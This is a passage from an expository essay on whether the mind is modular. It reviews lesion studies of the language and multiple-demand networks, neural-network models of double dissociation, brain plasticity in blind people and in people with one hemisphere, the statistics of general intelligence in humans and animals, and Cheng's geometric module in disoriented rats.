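The evidence that a specialised region is needed is better for faces. Allison, Ginter and colleagues, in *Face recognition in human extrastriate cortex*, recorded from electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex in 24 patients. Small areas of the fusiform and inferior temporal gyri gave a distinctive electrical response to faces but not to cars, butterflies or scrambled faces. When the researchers stimulated the same region, patients were often temporarily unable to name familiar faces. Naming a face takes more than recognising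 it, so stimulation might have interfered with a later step. But some patients lose face recognition after damage in the same area, and together these findings are good evidence that the region is both specialised for faces and needed to recognise them normally.

### The language and multiple-demand networks

Much of the later work has focused on two larger systems. The language network consists of areas in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes, mostly on the left. Researchers locate it by comparing the brain's response to sentences with its response to lists of made-up words. The multiple-demand network, which the neuroscientist John Duncan described, consists of frontal and parietal areas on both sides that become more active when almost any task gets harder. Researchers can locate it by comparing the response when people remember eight positions in a grid with the response when they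 remember four.

In Fodor's terms, the multiple-demand network looks like a horizontal faculty, because it serves thought about many subjects. Damage to the frontal lobe can reduce fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without much help from past learning. But a patient with such damage may have lost parts of both networks, because they lie side by side in the frontal lobe. Their exact positions also vary between people.

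Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues (2018), in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, tried to separate their contributions in 80 patients. They first made two maps from scans of healthy volunteers, 63 for the multiple-demand network and 220 for the language network. Each map gives, for every voxel *v*, the proportion *p*(*v*) of volunteers who activated it. They then calculated each patient's damage to a network as

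damage = voxel volume × sum over all voxels of *d*(*v*) × *p*(*v*)

where *d*(*v*) is 1 if the injury includes the voxel and 0 if it doesn't. A damaged voxel that half the volunteers activated therefore counts half as much as one that they all activated. The researchers also estimated how far each patient's fluid intelligence had fallen, by comparing two puzzle tests with the scores they would expect from the patient's age and estimated IQ before the injury.

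More damage to the multiple-demand network went with a larger fall in fluid intelligence (a correlation of −0.304), while damage to the language network made no detectable difference (0.043). The result held among just the 44 patients with frontal injuries. Patients also took a verbal fluency test, in which they produced as many words as they could beginning with F, A or S. Damage to the language network predicted poorer fluency (−0.275), but damage to the multiple-demand network did not.

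A correlation of −0.304 means that the measure of damage accounts for about 9% of the variation between patients, so it would be a poor guide to what any one patient will lose. Patients with higher fluid intelligence also tended to produce more words, and the researchers adjusted the fluency scores for fluid intelligence before comparing them with the damage. This adjustment probably also removed some of the effect of multiple-demand damage on fluency. Damage to the language network seems to spare reasoning, but damage to the multiple-demand network may still affect performance on language tests, so the two networks may be less independent than the double dissociation suggests.

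### A larger study with a different result

In *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* (2022), Cipolotti, Ruffle and colleagues tested 227 patients with damage on one side of the brain and 165 healthy people. Each person was given 12 problems from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, in which people choose the figure that completes a pattern. Healthy people solved 8.7 on average, patients with left frontal damage 7.7, and patients with right frontal damage 6.5. Patients with damage elsewhere solved about 8.1, which was not reliably different from the healthy group.

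Damage to the multiple-demand network did not predict these scores. Among the patients with brain images, the 153 with damage to the network did no worse than the 23 without it, after the researchers adjusted for age and earlier ability. The extent of the damage made no difference either.

This conflicts with Woolgar and colleagues less than it seems, because the two groups measured the extent of damage differently. Cipolotti and colleagues used the percentage of the injury that fell inside the network. Suppose one patient loses 2 cubic centimetres of brain, all inside the network, and another loses 80, half of it inside. The first patient scores 100% and the second 50%, although the second has lost twenty times as much of the network. This measure could easily miss an effect of total damage. The comparison between patients with and without network damage avoids this problem, but one side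 has only 23 patients.

When Cipolotti and colleagues looked at each part of the multiple-demand network separately, damage to a part in the right frontal lobe did predict lower scores. They also tried to correct for the way injuries spread. A stroke follows the arteries, so it often damages the same neighbouring areas together, and an area that doesn't affect scores can seem important because it is usually damaged along with one that does. The researchers built a statistical network with two layers of links between locations, one recording how often each pair was damaged together and the other how badly those patients did on the test. They then looked for groups of locations that stood out in the scores. They again found mainly areas in the right frontal lobe, with a weak contribution from the parietal lobe.

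Both studies support a link between frontal damage and poorer reasoning. Their results differ on whether the left side and the parietal lobe matter as much as the multiple-demand account implies. Part of the difference may come from the tests used. Cipolotti and colleagues mention their earlier study, in which right frontal damage impaired performance on Raven's matrices and left frontal damage impaired performance on a verbal reasoning test. Their group without frontal damage also included patients with temporal and occipital injuries, which could have diluted any effect of parietal damage.

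Neither study included patients with marked language problems, so the two studies alone cannot show that reasoning survives a severe loss of language. The cases of aphasia are more informative on that question.

Damage to the connections between areas may matter as well. *Distributed neural system for general intelligence revealed by lesion mapping* (Gläscher, Rudrauf and colleagues, 2010) combined many tests into a measure of the g factor for 241 patients. Low scores were associated with damage to a limited set of frontal and parietal areas and to the nerve fibres that connect them. Damage to such fibres can stop two areas from working together properly even if both are intact.

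### Syntax and meaning

If language is separable from reasoning, it might itself consist of smaller modules, one for grammar and another for word meaning. In 2020, Fedorenko and her colleagues looked for this division voxel by voxel and found no part of the language network that responded to grammar but not to word meaning.

The two may be hard to separate because the network mainly combines them. Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, argue that it responds chiefly to composition, the building of larger meanings out of words. Scrambling nearby words in a sentence has surprisingly little effect on the network's response. *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network* attributes this to people's ability to put the words back in order as they read, rather than to the network being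 insensitive to grammar. The network responds fully whenever people can work out a grammatical structure, whether from the original order or after reordering the words.

Brain regions may still differ in how sensitive they are to grammar and meaning. *Information-Restricted Neural Language Models Reveal Different Brain Regions' Sensitivity to Semantics, Syntax, and Context* tested how well language models trained on only the grammatical or only the semantic features of a text could predict people's brain activity. Both kinds of model predicted activity across a wide network, but their relative success varied between regions. A region could therefore be more sensitive to grammar than its neighbour without being a grammar module.

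### A double dissociation from a shared network

Separate modules are only one possible explanation for the double dissociations between language and other abilities. David Plaut demonstrated another with an artificial neural network that learned to read.

Some patients with brain damage read concrete words, such as "chair", better than abstract ones, such as "truth". Others do the reverse. The usual inference is that the brain has a separate part for each kind of word. In Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), however, the network used the same connections for both kinds. *Commentary on Thomas* explains how it worked:

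1. Feed-forward connections carried information from a word's spelling towards its meaning. Recurrent connections, which form loops, then helped the network settle on that meaning.
2. Plaut represented a meaning as a set of features and gave concrete words more features than abstract words. The recurrent connections could use these extra features to fill in what was missing, so concrete words depended less on the feed-forward connections.
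3. When he damaged the feed-forward connections, the network did relatively badly on abstract words, which had less help from the loops.
4. When he damaged the recurrent connections, it did relatively badly on concrete words, which had relied on that help.

A neuropsychologist who saw only the reading scores would wrongly infer one module for abstract words and another for concrete words. The network did have two sets of connections that did different work, and the double dissociation was a sign of this difference, but it did not show what each set did. Plaut's result therefore still allows researchers to infer from patients that the brain has parts that do different work, but those parts need not match the names of the tests.

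Chance can also produce double dissociations. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett found apparent cases in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and argued that they were just the two ends of a bell curve. Suppose someone randomly damages 1,000 copies of a network and compares each copy's scores on two equally difficult tasks. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 23 copies will be better at the first task by more than two standard deviations, and about 23 will be better at the second by the same margin. Someone who reported only these extreme copies would seem to have found two modules.

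This is a serious problem for reports of single patients, whom researchers often write about because they are unusual. It applies less to Woolgar and colleagues, who looked for a trend across a group of patients rather than picking out the most striking cases. Plaut's objection still applies, though. The multiple-demand network might hold information in mind or keep attention on a goal, and puzzles might require this more than word lists do. Damage to the network would then reduce fluid intelligence even if the network were not a module for reasoning.

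Chance is unlikely to explain the results from the men with aphasia, because all three did far better at arithmetic than at grammar. But here too, the lost part might do something other than grammar as such. As Chater recommended, each case should be judged by which theories it rules out. These three cases rule out the theory that adults must put an arithmetic problem into grammatical language before they can solve it.

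### Regions with more than one use

The cognitive scientist Michael Anderson pointed out that the same brain region often takes part in very different tasks, which he called neural reuse. He argued that evolution and learning often produce a new ability by combining existing circuits in a new way, while the circuits keep their earlier uses. Two abilities might then differ mainly in how the same regions work together.

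The multiple-demand network fits this description well. One map that Woolgar and colleagues used came from seven demanding tasks, and the network was more active during the harder versions. The face area fits less well, and so does the language network, which other kinds of problem solving do not seem to activate. Reuse therefore seems to be common in some parts of the brain but less common in others.

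Overlap in a scan can also mislead. A voxel contains a very large number of nerve cells, so two tasks may activate the same voxel through different cells. The tasks may instead share cells that perform a single operation both need, in which case the region would count as a module by Barrett and Kurzban's functional definition. Either way, surgery on a region that serves many tasks is risky because damage there could affect all of them.

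### Visual cortex in people born blind

A region's function can also change with experience. In sighted people, the occipital cortex at the back of the brain processes vision. In people born blind, it responds to language, and according to *Neural representation of nouns and verbs in congenitally blind and sighted individuals*, the response grows as the language becomes more complex. *Prevalence of increases in functional connectivity in visual, somatosensory and language areas* cites Marina Bedny and her colleagues, who did some of the main work on this, for the view that this cortex shares properties with the classical language areas. It also reports that Broca's area, a frontal region important for language, had more altered connections in people born blind than any other area of the cortex. Five visual areas had stronger links with it than in sighted people.

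Some parts of the visual cortex change less in blind people. The review *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* describes a theory in which regions keep their functions and only receive different inputs. An area that responds to visual motion in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people, and the face area responds when they feel a face with their hands. These regions seem to be specialised for a kind of problem more than for a sense. The theory explains responses to language less well, since analysing a sentence is not obviously the same problem as analysing an image. According to the review, researchers still disagree about the mechanisms.

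They also disagree about whether blind people need this activity to understand language. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* mentions an experiment in which magnetic stimulation over the back of the head made people born blind worse at producing verbs. Most of their errors concerned meaning. But the same paper found only weak signs of detailed word meanings in the early visual areas and leaves open whether they matter for behaviour. The activity might help mainly with whole sentences or be a side effect of the altered connections.

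Fodor listed fixed neural architecture as one mark of a module. The findings from blind people are evidence against a strong version of that idea, in which a piece of cortex can do only one job from birth. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which a region becomes specialised as a person grows up and is then hard to change.

### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy. Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Functional Connectivity of the Brain in Adults with a Single Cerebral Hemisphere*, examined six adults who had had this operation as children. The average score on the two scales below is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115:

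| Person | Hemisphere removed | Age at surgery | Verbal comprehension | Perceptual organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 7 years | 105 | 74 |
| 2 | Left | 6 years | 101 | 95 |
| 3 | Left | 8 years | 109 | 89 |
| 4 | Right | 11 years | 118 | 86 |
| 5 | Right | 4 years | 109 | 95 |
| 6 | Right | 3 months | 91 | 72 |

The left hemisphere does most of the language processing in most adults, yet the two people who had lost theirs had normal verbal scores. In an adult, sudden damage to the left hemisphere can cause lasting aphasia, as it did in the three men who could still do arithmetic. A child's right hemisphere can evidently take over much of the language processing. In the two people who had surgery, this may have begun long before the operation, because both had a stroke around the time of birth.

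Recovery was incomplete. All six scored lower on the perceptual scale than on the verbal one, by about 20 points on average. People who have had this operation are also commonly weak on one side of the body and blind in half of their visual field. Kliemann and colleagues chose people who were doing well, so we can't infer from these scores how well most patients do.

The researchers scanned the six people at rest and measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. They divided the remaining hemisphere into 200 areas that belong to seven networks in healthy people. The links within each network were about as strong as in the healthy comparison groups, but those between networks were stronger. In four of the six people, the average link between networks was above the 95th percentile of a sample of 1,482 healthy people. If such correlations reflect real interactions,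 these brains still have their subsystems but are less nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, because the weak links between them have become stronger.

The same change can follow surgery in an adult. Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, scanned a high-functioning middle-aged man six years after surgeons had disconnected most of one hemisphere because of a massive stroke. The links between all seven networks in his remaining hemisphere were stronger than in 20 healthy people. The stronger links might help such brains compensate, or they might be a consequence of the injury with no benefit.

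The normal links within networks are also weaker evidence of normal thinking than they might appear. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two patients whose right hemisphere was still in the skull but had no connection to the left. Blood flow in the isolated hemisphere was well below normal, and the paper infers a lower level of consciousness there. Yet the hemisphere still had recognisable networks for vision, movement and attention. A hemisphere can therefore keep this organisation even when it contributes little or nothing to what the person does.

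In people who live well with one hemisphere, the remaining hemisphere had to learn the missing work while it continued with its own, and its connections changed along the way. The man in the case report had had six years to adapt when the researchers scanned him, and the six adults had had between 14 and 22 years. These cases may therefore not mean that parts of the brain are replaceable in the way a dishwasher is, because a new dishwasher with standard connections needs no such period of adjustment.

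## Test batteries and general intelligence in humans and animals

Test scores from healthy people also provide evidence about the parts of the mind. Scores on different tests are correlated, and the g factor summarises these correlations. Many psychologists explain them by a general intelligence that helps with every test, which at first seems hard to reconcile with a mind made of separate parts. In the past two decades, researchers have looked for the same correlations in mice, monkeys, dogs, birds and fish.

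### How psychologists extract g

The British psychologist Charles Spearman first noted these correlations in 1904. Psychologists call the pattern the positive manifold and have tried many times since then to find its cause, as Kyllonen recounts in a review for the OECD.

The usual way to summarise the pattern in one number is principal component analysis:

1. Researchers give the same tests to many people and put the scores on a common scale, so that each test has a variance of 1. (Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average.)
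2. They calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
3. They look for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win. This sum is the first principal component.
4. They divide its variance by the total variance of all the tests.

Suppose there are five tests and every pair correlates at 0.25. All the tests then get the same weight, 1/√5. The variance of the weighted sum is a fifth of the total of all the entries in the correlation table, which has five 1s along its diagonal and 20 other entries of 0.25. That gives (5 + 20 × 0.25)/5 = 2. The total variance of the tests is 5, so the first component takes 2/5, or 40%. In general, for *n* tests that all correlate at *r*,

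share of the first component = (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)/*n*

If the correlations differ from pair to pair, the first component takes at least the share that this formula gives for their average. Five uncorrelated tests would still give a first component with 20% of the variance, since something has to come first. The share therefore means little without the number of tests:

| Number of tests | No correlation | Average of 0.1 | Average of 0.25 | Average of 0.5 |
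|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 28% | 40% | 60% |
| 15 | 7% | 16% | 30% | 53% |

*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* mentions that a g factor is one that explains more than 30% of the variance. Three uncorrelated tests would also pass that threshold.

Some researchers instead use factor analysis, which models only the variance that tests share. In the example with five tests, a single factor would account for 25% of the total variance rather than 40%. Each test's loading, which is its correlation with the factor, would be 0.5.

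The evidence for a positive manifold in humans is very strong. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, credit its wide acceptance to John Carroll's analysis of more than 460 data sets. They report that g accounts for about 40% of the variance. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, put the figure at about half and note that full intelligence tests typically contain 11 to 17 measures. With 15 measures, a first component of 40% to 50% requires an average correlation of about 0.36 to 0.46. According to Burkart and colleagues, g also predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than narrower abilities do. This does not settle what produces the correlations between tests.

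### Test batteries for animals

The best-known animal results come from Louis Matzel and his colleagues, who gave mice five tasks that each tested a different kind of learning. Flaim and Blaisdell report that performance correlated positively across all five in several experiments, and that the first factor accounted for 38–43% of the variance. If these figures are shares of a first principal component, they imply an average correlation between tasks of only about 0.23 to 0.29, which is clearly below the human level even though the percentages are similar to human ones. Because every task involved learning, the factor may also reflect learning speed more than a wider intelligence. The wider interpretation has some support, since mice that did well on the battery also did well on tests of working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, as people with high g do.

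In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave a broader set of 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys. One task tested whether a monkey would still reach behind barrier A after an experimenter had hidden food there five times and then, in full view, hidden it behind barrier B. Other tasks involved reaching around a transparent screen, telling quantities apart, following a moving object and grasping a raisin swinging on a string.

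The researchers fitted a model with one general factor. Loadings ran from 0.25 for the swinging raisin to 0.54 for the two barriers, so the factor accounted for between 6% and 29% of the variance in a task, and about 13% on average. The model implies a correlation of only about 0.12 between two typical tasks. It computes each loading as the square root of a share of variance, so no loading could be negative, and the fact that all were positive is not evidence of a general factor. A better test was whether the monkeys' estimated general ability predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a task. It did so in 64.5% of cases. When the researchers ran the same check on random numbers 10,000 times, only about 2% of the runs did better. There is probably a weak common influence on the monkeys' scores.

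Flaim and Blaisdell tested 22 pigeons, though not every bird completed every task:

- In symbolic matching, the birds learned which picture of an animal went with which picture of a food.
- In reversal learning, they learned that pecking one of two coloured circles brought food, after which the experimenters repeatedly switched the rewarded colour.
- In delayed matching, they had to remember a coloured circle for up to eight seconds. This task provided two measures, one for how well a bird told the colours apart and one for how fast its memory faded.
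- In the reaction-time task, they pecked whichever of eight circles lit up.

Not all the correlations between measures were positive, and two components of similar size accounted for 36% and 32% of the variance. Older pigeons scored lower on the component that consisted mainly of reaction time and symbolic matching. The researchers then left out reaction time, partly because they could not separate the time a pigeon takes to decide from the time it takes to move. All the remaining measures loaded positively on the first component, which accounted for 44% or 45% of the variance, depending on the stage of training.

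Flaim and Blaisdell consider this component similar to g, but the evidence is weak. Symbolic matching hardly contributed to it, with loadings of 0.25 and 0.16. Two of the remaining measures came from the same memory task. Even if four measures were unrelated, with about 17 birds the first component would by chance explain nearly 40% of the variance on average, and all four loadings would have the same sign one time in eight.

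Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024) addressed several of these weaknesses in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*. They tested 129 dogs on seven tasks, such as following a pointing finger, finding the opening of a box with food inside, holding eye contact and remembering which of five pots contained a treat. They later retested many of the dogs and dropped two tasks, pointing and attention, because the same dog's scores differed too much between sessions. The dogs were 2 to 14 years old, and old dogs may do worse on everything, which would make all the scores correlate even if each task depended on a separate part of the brain. Bognár and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses after removing the effect of age.

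One study of dogs found a common factor above the narrower ones. Most earlier studies of dogs had found several separate factors and no general one, but they had rotated their factors. Rotation redistributes the shared variance so that each test loads mainly on one factor. This makes the factors easier to interpret but can also hide a common factor. An earlier study of border collies found signs of a general factor, but it used only three tasks, and one of them was unreliable.

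According to Flaim and Blaisdell, most bird species tested so far resemble mice and humans. Song sparrows are an exception. Their scores produced two factors, and some tasks did not load on the first. *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, a study of a wild bird, found that birds with higher general performance were less successful at raising young to the point of leaving the nest.

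Researchers have found no evidence of general intelligence in fish (Aellen et al., 2021, *No Evidence for General Intelligence in a Fish*). They have mainly studied the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In a later study of the same species, *Cleaner wrasse failed in early testing stages*, researchers expected the fish to do poorly on complex working memory tests because they apparently lacked a g factor.

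### Weak correlations and unreliable tests

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, combined 555 correlations between pairs of cognitive tests in animals. The average was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, an animal's score on one test would explain only about 3% of the variation in another, which Poirier and colleagues regard as relatively weak support for general intelligence. Yet if five tests had this average correlation, the first component would explain at least 35% of the variation in scores, which is above the 30% threshold.

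They also warned that methods that reduce many scores to a few components can produce spurious results if researchers misapply them. They instead analysed a set of cognitive traits together with data on how closely the animals were related, and kept the traits separate. They found genetic links between particular traits that a single summary score would have hidden.

A low correlation may also result from poor measurement. The reliability of a test is the correlation between the scores when the same individuals take it twice under the same conditions. If chance affects each score, the correlation between two tests will be lower than the correlation between the abilities behind them:

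observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Two abilities that correlate at 0.46 would show a correlation of about 0.18 if both tests had a reliability of 0.4. Two well-measured abilities that were nearly unrelated could give the same figure. The average correlation that Poirier and colleagues found in animals could therefore reflect either case, and researchers can't tell which without knowing how reliable the tests were.

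Standard laboratory tasks for people can be unreliable. Ackerman (2020) cites an examination of seven widely used tasks with reliabilities from 0 to 0.82. Animal researchers usually have fewer subjects and can't explain the task to them. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated a few of the tamarin tasks, some seemed rather unreliable. The song sparrows performed inconsistently from year to year, which may be why their scores did not form a single factor. In *Cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus perform above chance in a “matching-to-sample” experiment*, the fish did better than chance at picking the symbol that matched a sample, but individual fish performed inconsistently. Scores that don't predict a fish's later performance on the same task can hardly predict its performance on another, so the negative results from this species may be due as much to the tests as to the fish.

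An animal may also do well on one version of a task and poorly on another meant to measure the same ability. *The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a review of 44 studies on 25 species, treats consistency across versions of a task separately from consistency over time. *The performance of cleaner wrasse, Labroides dimidiatus, in a reversal learning task* (Gingins, Marcadier and colleagues, 2018) found that the fish's performance varied with the procedure and apparatus. The pigeons' scores on the third, fourth and fifth reversals correlated strongly with each other, but not with their scores on the first two. Flaim and Blaisdell inferred that the early reversals tested a different ability, and used only the average of the last two in their analysis. A test that stopped after two reversals would have had the same name but ranked the birds differently. *Intra-individual variation in performance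 on novel variants of similar tasks* argues that such differences influence whether a single factor seems to explain an animal's scores.

Other flaws can inflate the correlations between tasks. Most tasks reward the animal with food, so a hungry or bold animal may do better on all of them without being more intelligent. A battery will also tend to produce a single factor if every task depends on associative learning (learning links between events).

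Flaim and Blaisdell mention a study in which children's ability to learn which picture brought a reward was unrelated to their IQ. Harder tasks, in which people learn several words that go with a cue, do correlate with IQ. In mice and birds, even simple associative learning correlates with the general factor (g). This may be because the stimuli and procedures are new to the animals, and new tasks tend to depend more on g. The factor in animals may also consist largely of something that matters much less in people.

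### Why g is compatible with modules

Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, proposed a model in which a general factor appears without any general ability. In this model, the mind contains a very large number of small, independent elements, which he called bonds. Each test uses a random selection of bonds, and a person's score is the sum of their qualities.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements and each test uses 250 of them. A second test will then share about a quarter of those 250 with the first, or about 62. In general, if each test uses a fraction *p* of *N* elements, it uses *pN* elements and shares about *p*²*N* with any other test. If all the elements vary equally and independently between people, the correlation between two scores is the number of shared elements divided by the number that each test uses:

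correlation ≈ *p*²*N* / *pN* = *p*

With *p* = 0.25, five tests will correlate at about 0.25, and the first component will explain about 40% of the variance, as in the example above, but only about one of the 1,000 elements contributes to all five tests.

The same correlations could come from a mind with a general part that every test needs, provided that differences in this part account for a quarter of the variance in each score. They could also come from completely separate modules, one for each test, if a common influence such as health or schooling accounts for a quarter of the variance in the quality of each. No one could tell these three minds apart from the test scores alone, but disabling parts of them would have different effects:

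| Design | Why the scores correlate | Effect on test B of disabling everything test A uses |
|---|---|---|
| A general part, plus a special part for each test | People differ in the quality of the general part | B loses the general part |
| Thomson's many small elements | The tests happen to share elements | B loses about a quarter of its elements |
| A separate module for each test | Common influences affect the quality of all the modules | None |

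The last row shows why a g factor cannot refute modularity. Banerjee and colleagues similarly suggested that, in their monkeys, variation in some basic property of nervous tissue could raise or lower the performance of many specialised modules together. The number task, for example, may depend on one system for exact small counts and another for approximate large quantities, but both are made of nerve cells, so the same variation could affect both.

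A g factor doesn't support modularity either. Choosing between the three designs requires evidence about the effects of damage, such as Woolgar and colleagues' study of the multiple-demand network.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the theory of mutualism in 2006 to explain how the correlations develop over time. Under this theory, a child starts with independent abilities, and growth in one helps others grow. For instance, a larger vocabulary might make it easier to reason about a problem, and better reasoning might help the child work out the meaning of new words. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cognitive Abilities Seem to Reinforce Each Other in Adolescence* describes evidence for such effects in teenagers. If mutualism is right, a positive manifold in adults is weak evidence about whether their abilities were separate at birth. Burkart and colleagues add that larger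 brains take longer to mature, which gives abilities more time to help each other and might explain why the effect would be stronger in some species.

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is closer to Thomson's, but the overlap is not random. Many kinds of test need the same few control processes, such as working memory, along with more specialised ones. A weak control process limits performance on these tests, because good specialised processes cannot make up for it. This fits the correlation between g and working memory, which Burkart and colleagues put at 0.72 on average. The theory also implies a mixed design, in which damage to a control process would affect many more tests than damage to a specialised one.

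*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* adds that g describes a sample of a population and does not measure how general any individual's abilities are. A hundred exact copies of one very versatile animal, or of one computer program, would get the same scores apart from chance, so there would be no correlations from which to extract g.

### Modules that animals acquire by learning

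Burkart and colleagues proposed how general intelligence could itself produce modules. They distinguish primary modules, which evolution has shaped and which develop in much the same way in every member of a species, from secondary modules, which are skills that an individual learns and practises until they become automatic. An example of a primary module is the one that makes young cats respond to small moving objects with hunting movements. Someone who has practised algebra for years may solve an equation with a secondary module.

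Both kinds of skill are fast and take little effort, so we cannot use these two features from Fodor's list to tell where a skill came from. Burkart and colleagues suggest looking at how skills vary. Primary modules should be much the same throughout a species, while secondary ones should depend on each animal's experience. Their example is chimpanzees, which see a stick as a possible tool only if they come from a community that uses tools, although the communities do not differ genetically. The test is reasonable, but variation is not conclusive, because an evolved module for learning, such as the desert ant's, would also produce different results in different surroundings.

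The evolution of general intelligence is harder to explain than the evolution of a set of fixed skills. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and an animal that can learn anything may learn something useless. Burkart and colleagues think social learning largely solves this problem. A young animal that follows its mother, looks where she looks and copies what she eats will mostly learn things that have already kept another animal alive. Young aye-ayes, marmosets and orangutans are very wary of things they have not seen familiar animals handle. Selection for learning from others would also improve learning in general, because an animal that has watched a skill still has to practise it alone. Burkart and colleagues call this the cultural intelligence approach.

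Burkart and colleagues' article was published with many commentaries. In one of them, *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, Hauser (2017) objected that the article relied on three false premises: that theories of the mind are either modular or general, that modular systems are inflexible, and that people regard animal minds as purely modular. The first objection seems unfair, since Burkart and colleagues argue at length that modules and general processes can coexist, and they note that many broader definitions of a module allow for this. The second is stronger. Burkart and colleagues know that Carruthers regards most modules as learning systems, but for animals they treat a collection of fixed, inflexible adaptations as the rival hypothesis. If evolved modules can also learn, flexible behaviour is weaker evidence of general intelligence than they suppose.

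Other commentators thought that the choice between modules and g was too narrow. Several studies of mammals have failed to find g and instead support a few broad abilities, such as inference or working memory, each of which helps with many kinds of problem and so is broader than a module. Another group objected to the emphasis on social learning. They argued that evolution can favour general intelligence directly in animals that face unpredictable surroundings, and cited the octopus as an apparent exception to the rule that large brains require a long, safe life.

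The idea of secondary modules survives most of these objections and fits some of the evidence from patients. Arithmetic with written digits is presumably a secondary module, since people learn it at school and the notation is too recent for evolution to have shaped a mechanism for it. The three men with severe aphasia could still do it, so a skill can become separable from grammar even if people acquire it through general learning abilities.

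## Behavioural experiments and brain recordings in animals

A test battery measures how much individual animals differ, but not what information they use to solve a problem. Experimenters can find that out by controlling what an animal sees and smells. The psychologist Ken Cheng did this with rats in 1986, and his results became the best-known behavioural evidence for informational encapsulation in animals.

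### Cheng's disoriented rats

Cheng let a rat find food in a rectangular box, took the rat out, disoriented it and put it back to look for food in the same place. Each corner had a panel with its own pattern and scent (drawn in Hermer and Spelke, 1996), so the rat had plenty of cues to the correct end of the box. The rats often searched in the correct place, but also often in the diagonally opposite one. Psychologists call this a rotational error, because the rat behaves as if someone had turned the box halfway round. According to the review *Geometry, features, and orientation in vertebrate animals*, every rat made a significant number of these errors.

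The mistake makes sense if the rat used only the shape of the box. Suppose the food is in a corner with a long wall to the left and a short wall to the right. The diagonally opposite corner has the same arrangement, and the other two have the reverse. A rat that remembers the wall lengths and can tell left from right will rule out those two, but it can't choose between the correct corner and the one opposite without the patterns or scents.

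Cheng concluded that rats orient themselves using a geometric module, which records only the broad shape of a place. In *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators*, a later account of his work, he describes the place's other features as entries in a separate "feature bank" that the animal has to look up. The rats' search errors resemble the Müller-Lyer illusion. The rat's senses take in information that would correct the mistake, but the process that guides the search doesn't use it.

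The evidence came from only three rats in each experiment, but others soon found the same pattern. Rats that always found food in the same corner eventually learned which corner it was, though they still made rotational errors, according to *Reorienting in Virtual 3D Environments*. Hermer and Spelke found similar errors in children aged 18 to 24 months who searched a rectangular room for a hidden object after becoming disoriented. *The hippocampus is not a geometric module* reports that adults used both the room's shape and its distinctive features.

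The difference between children and adults fits Carruthers's proposal that language combines the outputs of different modules. A young child might know where the long wall is and which wall is blue, but lack the words to join the two facts into one thought. But if language were the only way to combine such facts, no animal without language should be able to do it.

### Larger rooms and striped walls

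Nora Newcombe and her colleagues found that children ignored a distinctively coloured wall in a room of 1.2 by 1.8 metres but could use one in a larger room (cited in Lee and Spelke, 2010). Children also searched by the room's shape alone when the hiding place stood away from the walls, or when they had to stay within a small part of the room. Room size has similar effects on other animals.

The effect of room size is hard to reconcile with a geometric module, because a process without access to colour should lack it in a room of any size. A defender of the module can say that a second process, which does use colour, has more influence in large rooms. That seems plausible, since a distant wall is a better guide to orientation because its direction changes less as a person moves.

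The theory also has difficulty explaining results from training experiments. In one effect, called blocking, an animal that has learned to find food by one cue learns less about a second cue introduced later. Lee, Austen and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features*, list several such interactions between landmarks and shape, including some in which a landmark helps an animal learn the shape. If landmarks alter how animals learn about shape, shape learning is not fully encapsulated. Supporters of the module reply that long training brings in general learning processes, which hide the module's contribution. They may be right, but this reply makes the theory hard to refute, because supporters can attribute any use of a landmark to another process. Lee and colleagues note that the field has no clear standards for what counts as evidence for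 either side.

They therefore returned to a task without long training, like Cheng's original one, and tested rats and chicks in three arenas. In a plain black rectangle, both species preferred the correct corner and its diagonal opposite, with no reliable preference between the two. In a square with one striped wall, the shape didn't help the animals find the food. When the food had been at a striped corner, the rats spent 72% of their time at the two striped corners but didn't distinguish left from right. When the food had been at a black corner, they showed no preference for the black corners. The chicks ignored the stripes in both cases, although other chicks learned to use the stripes when they reliably marked food.

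The third arena was a rectangle with one striped wall. The chicks again made rotational errors, but the nine rats tended to prefer the correct corner to its diagonal opposite. The rats' preference was only just significant (p = 0.05), so the experiment needs repeating with more animals. Fish had already combined shape and landmarks in a similar task. Language is therefore not necessary for combining these two kinds of information, though it may still help people to combine more complicated facts.

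These results weaken the claim that a geometric module alone controls where a disoriented animal looks, but they are compatible with a module that has a smaller role. A rat might use the shape of the box to narrow its search to two corners, and separately use the stripes to choose between them, since only one touches the striped wall. The two processes would combine only in the final choice, and the shape process could still be encapsulated.

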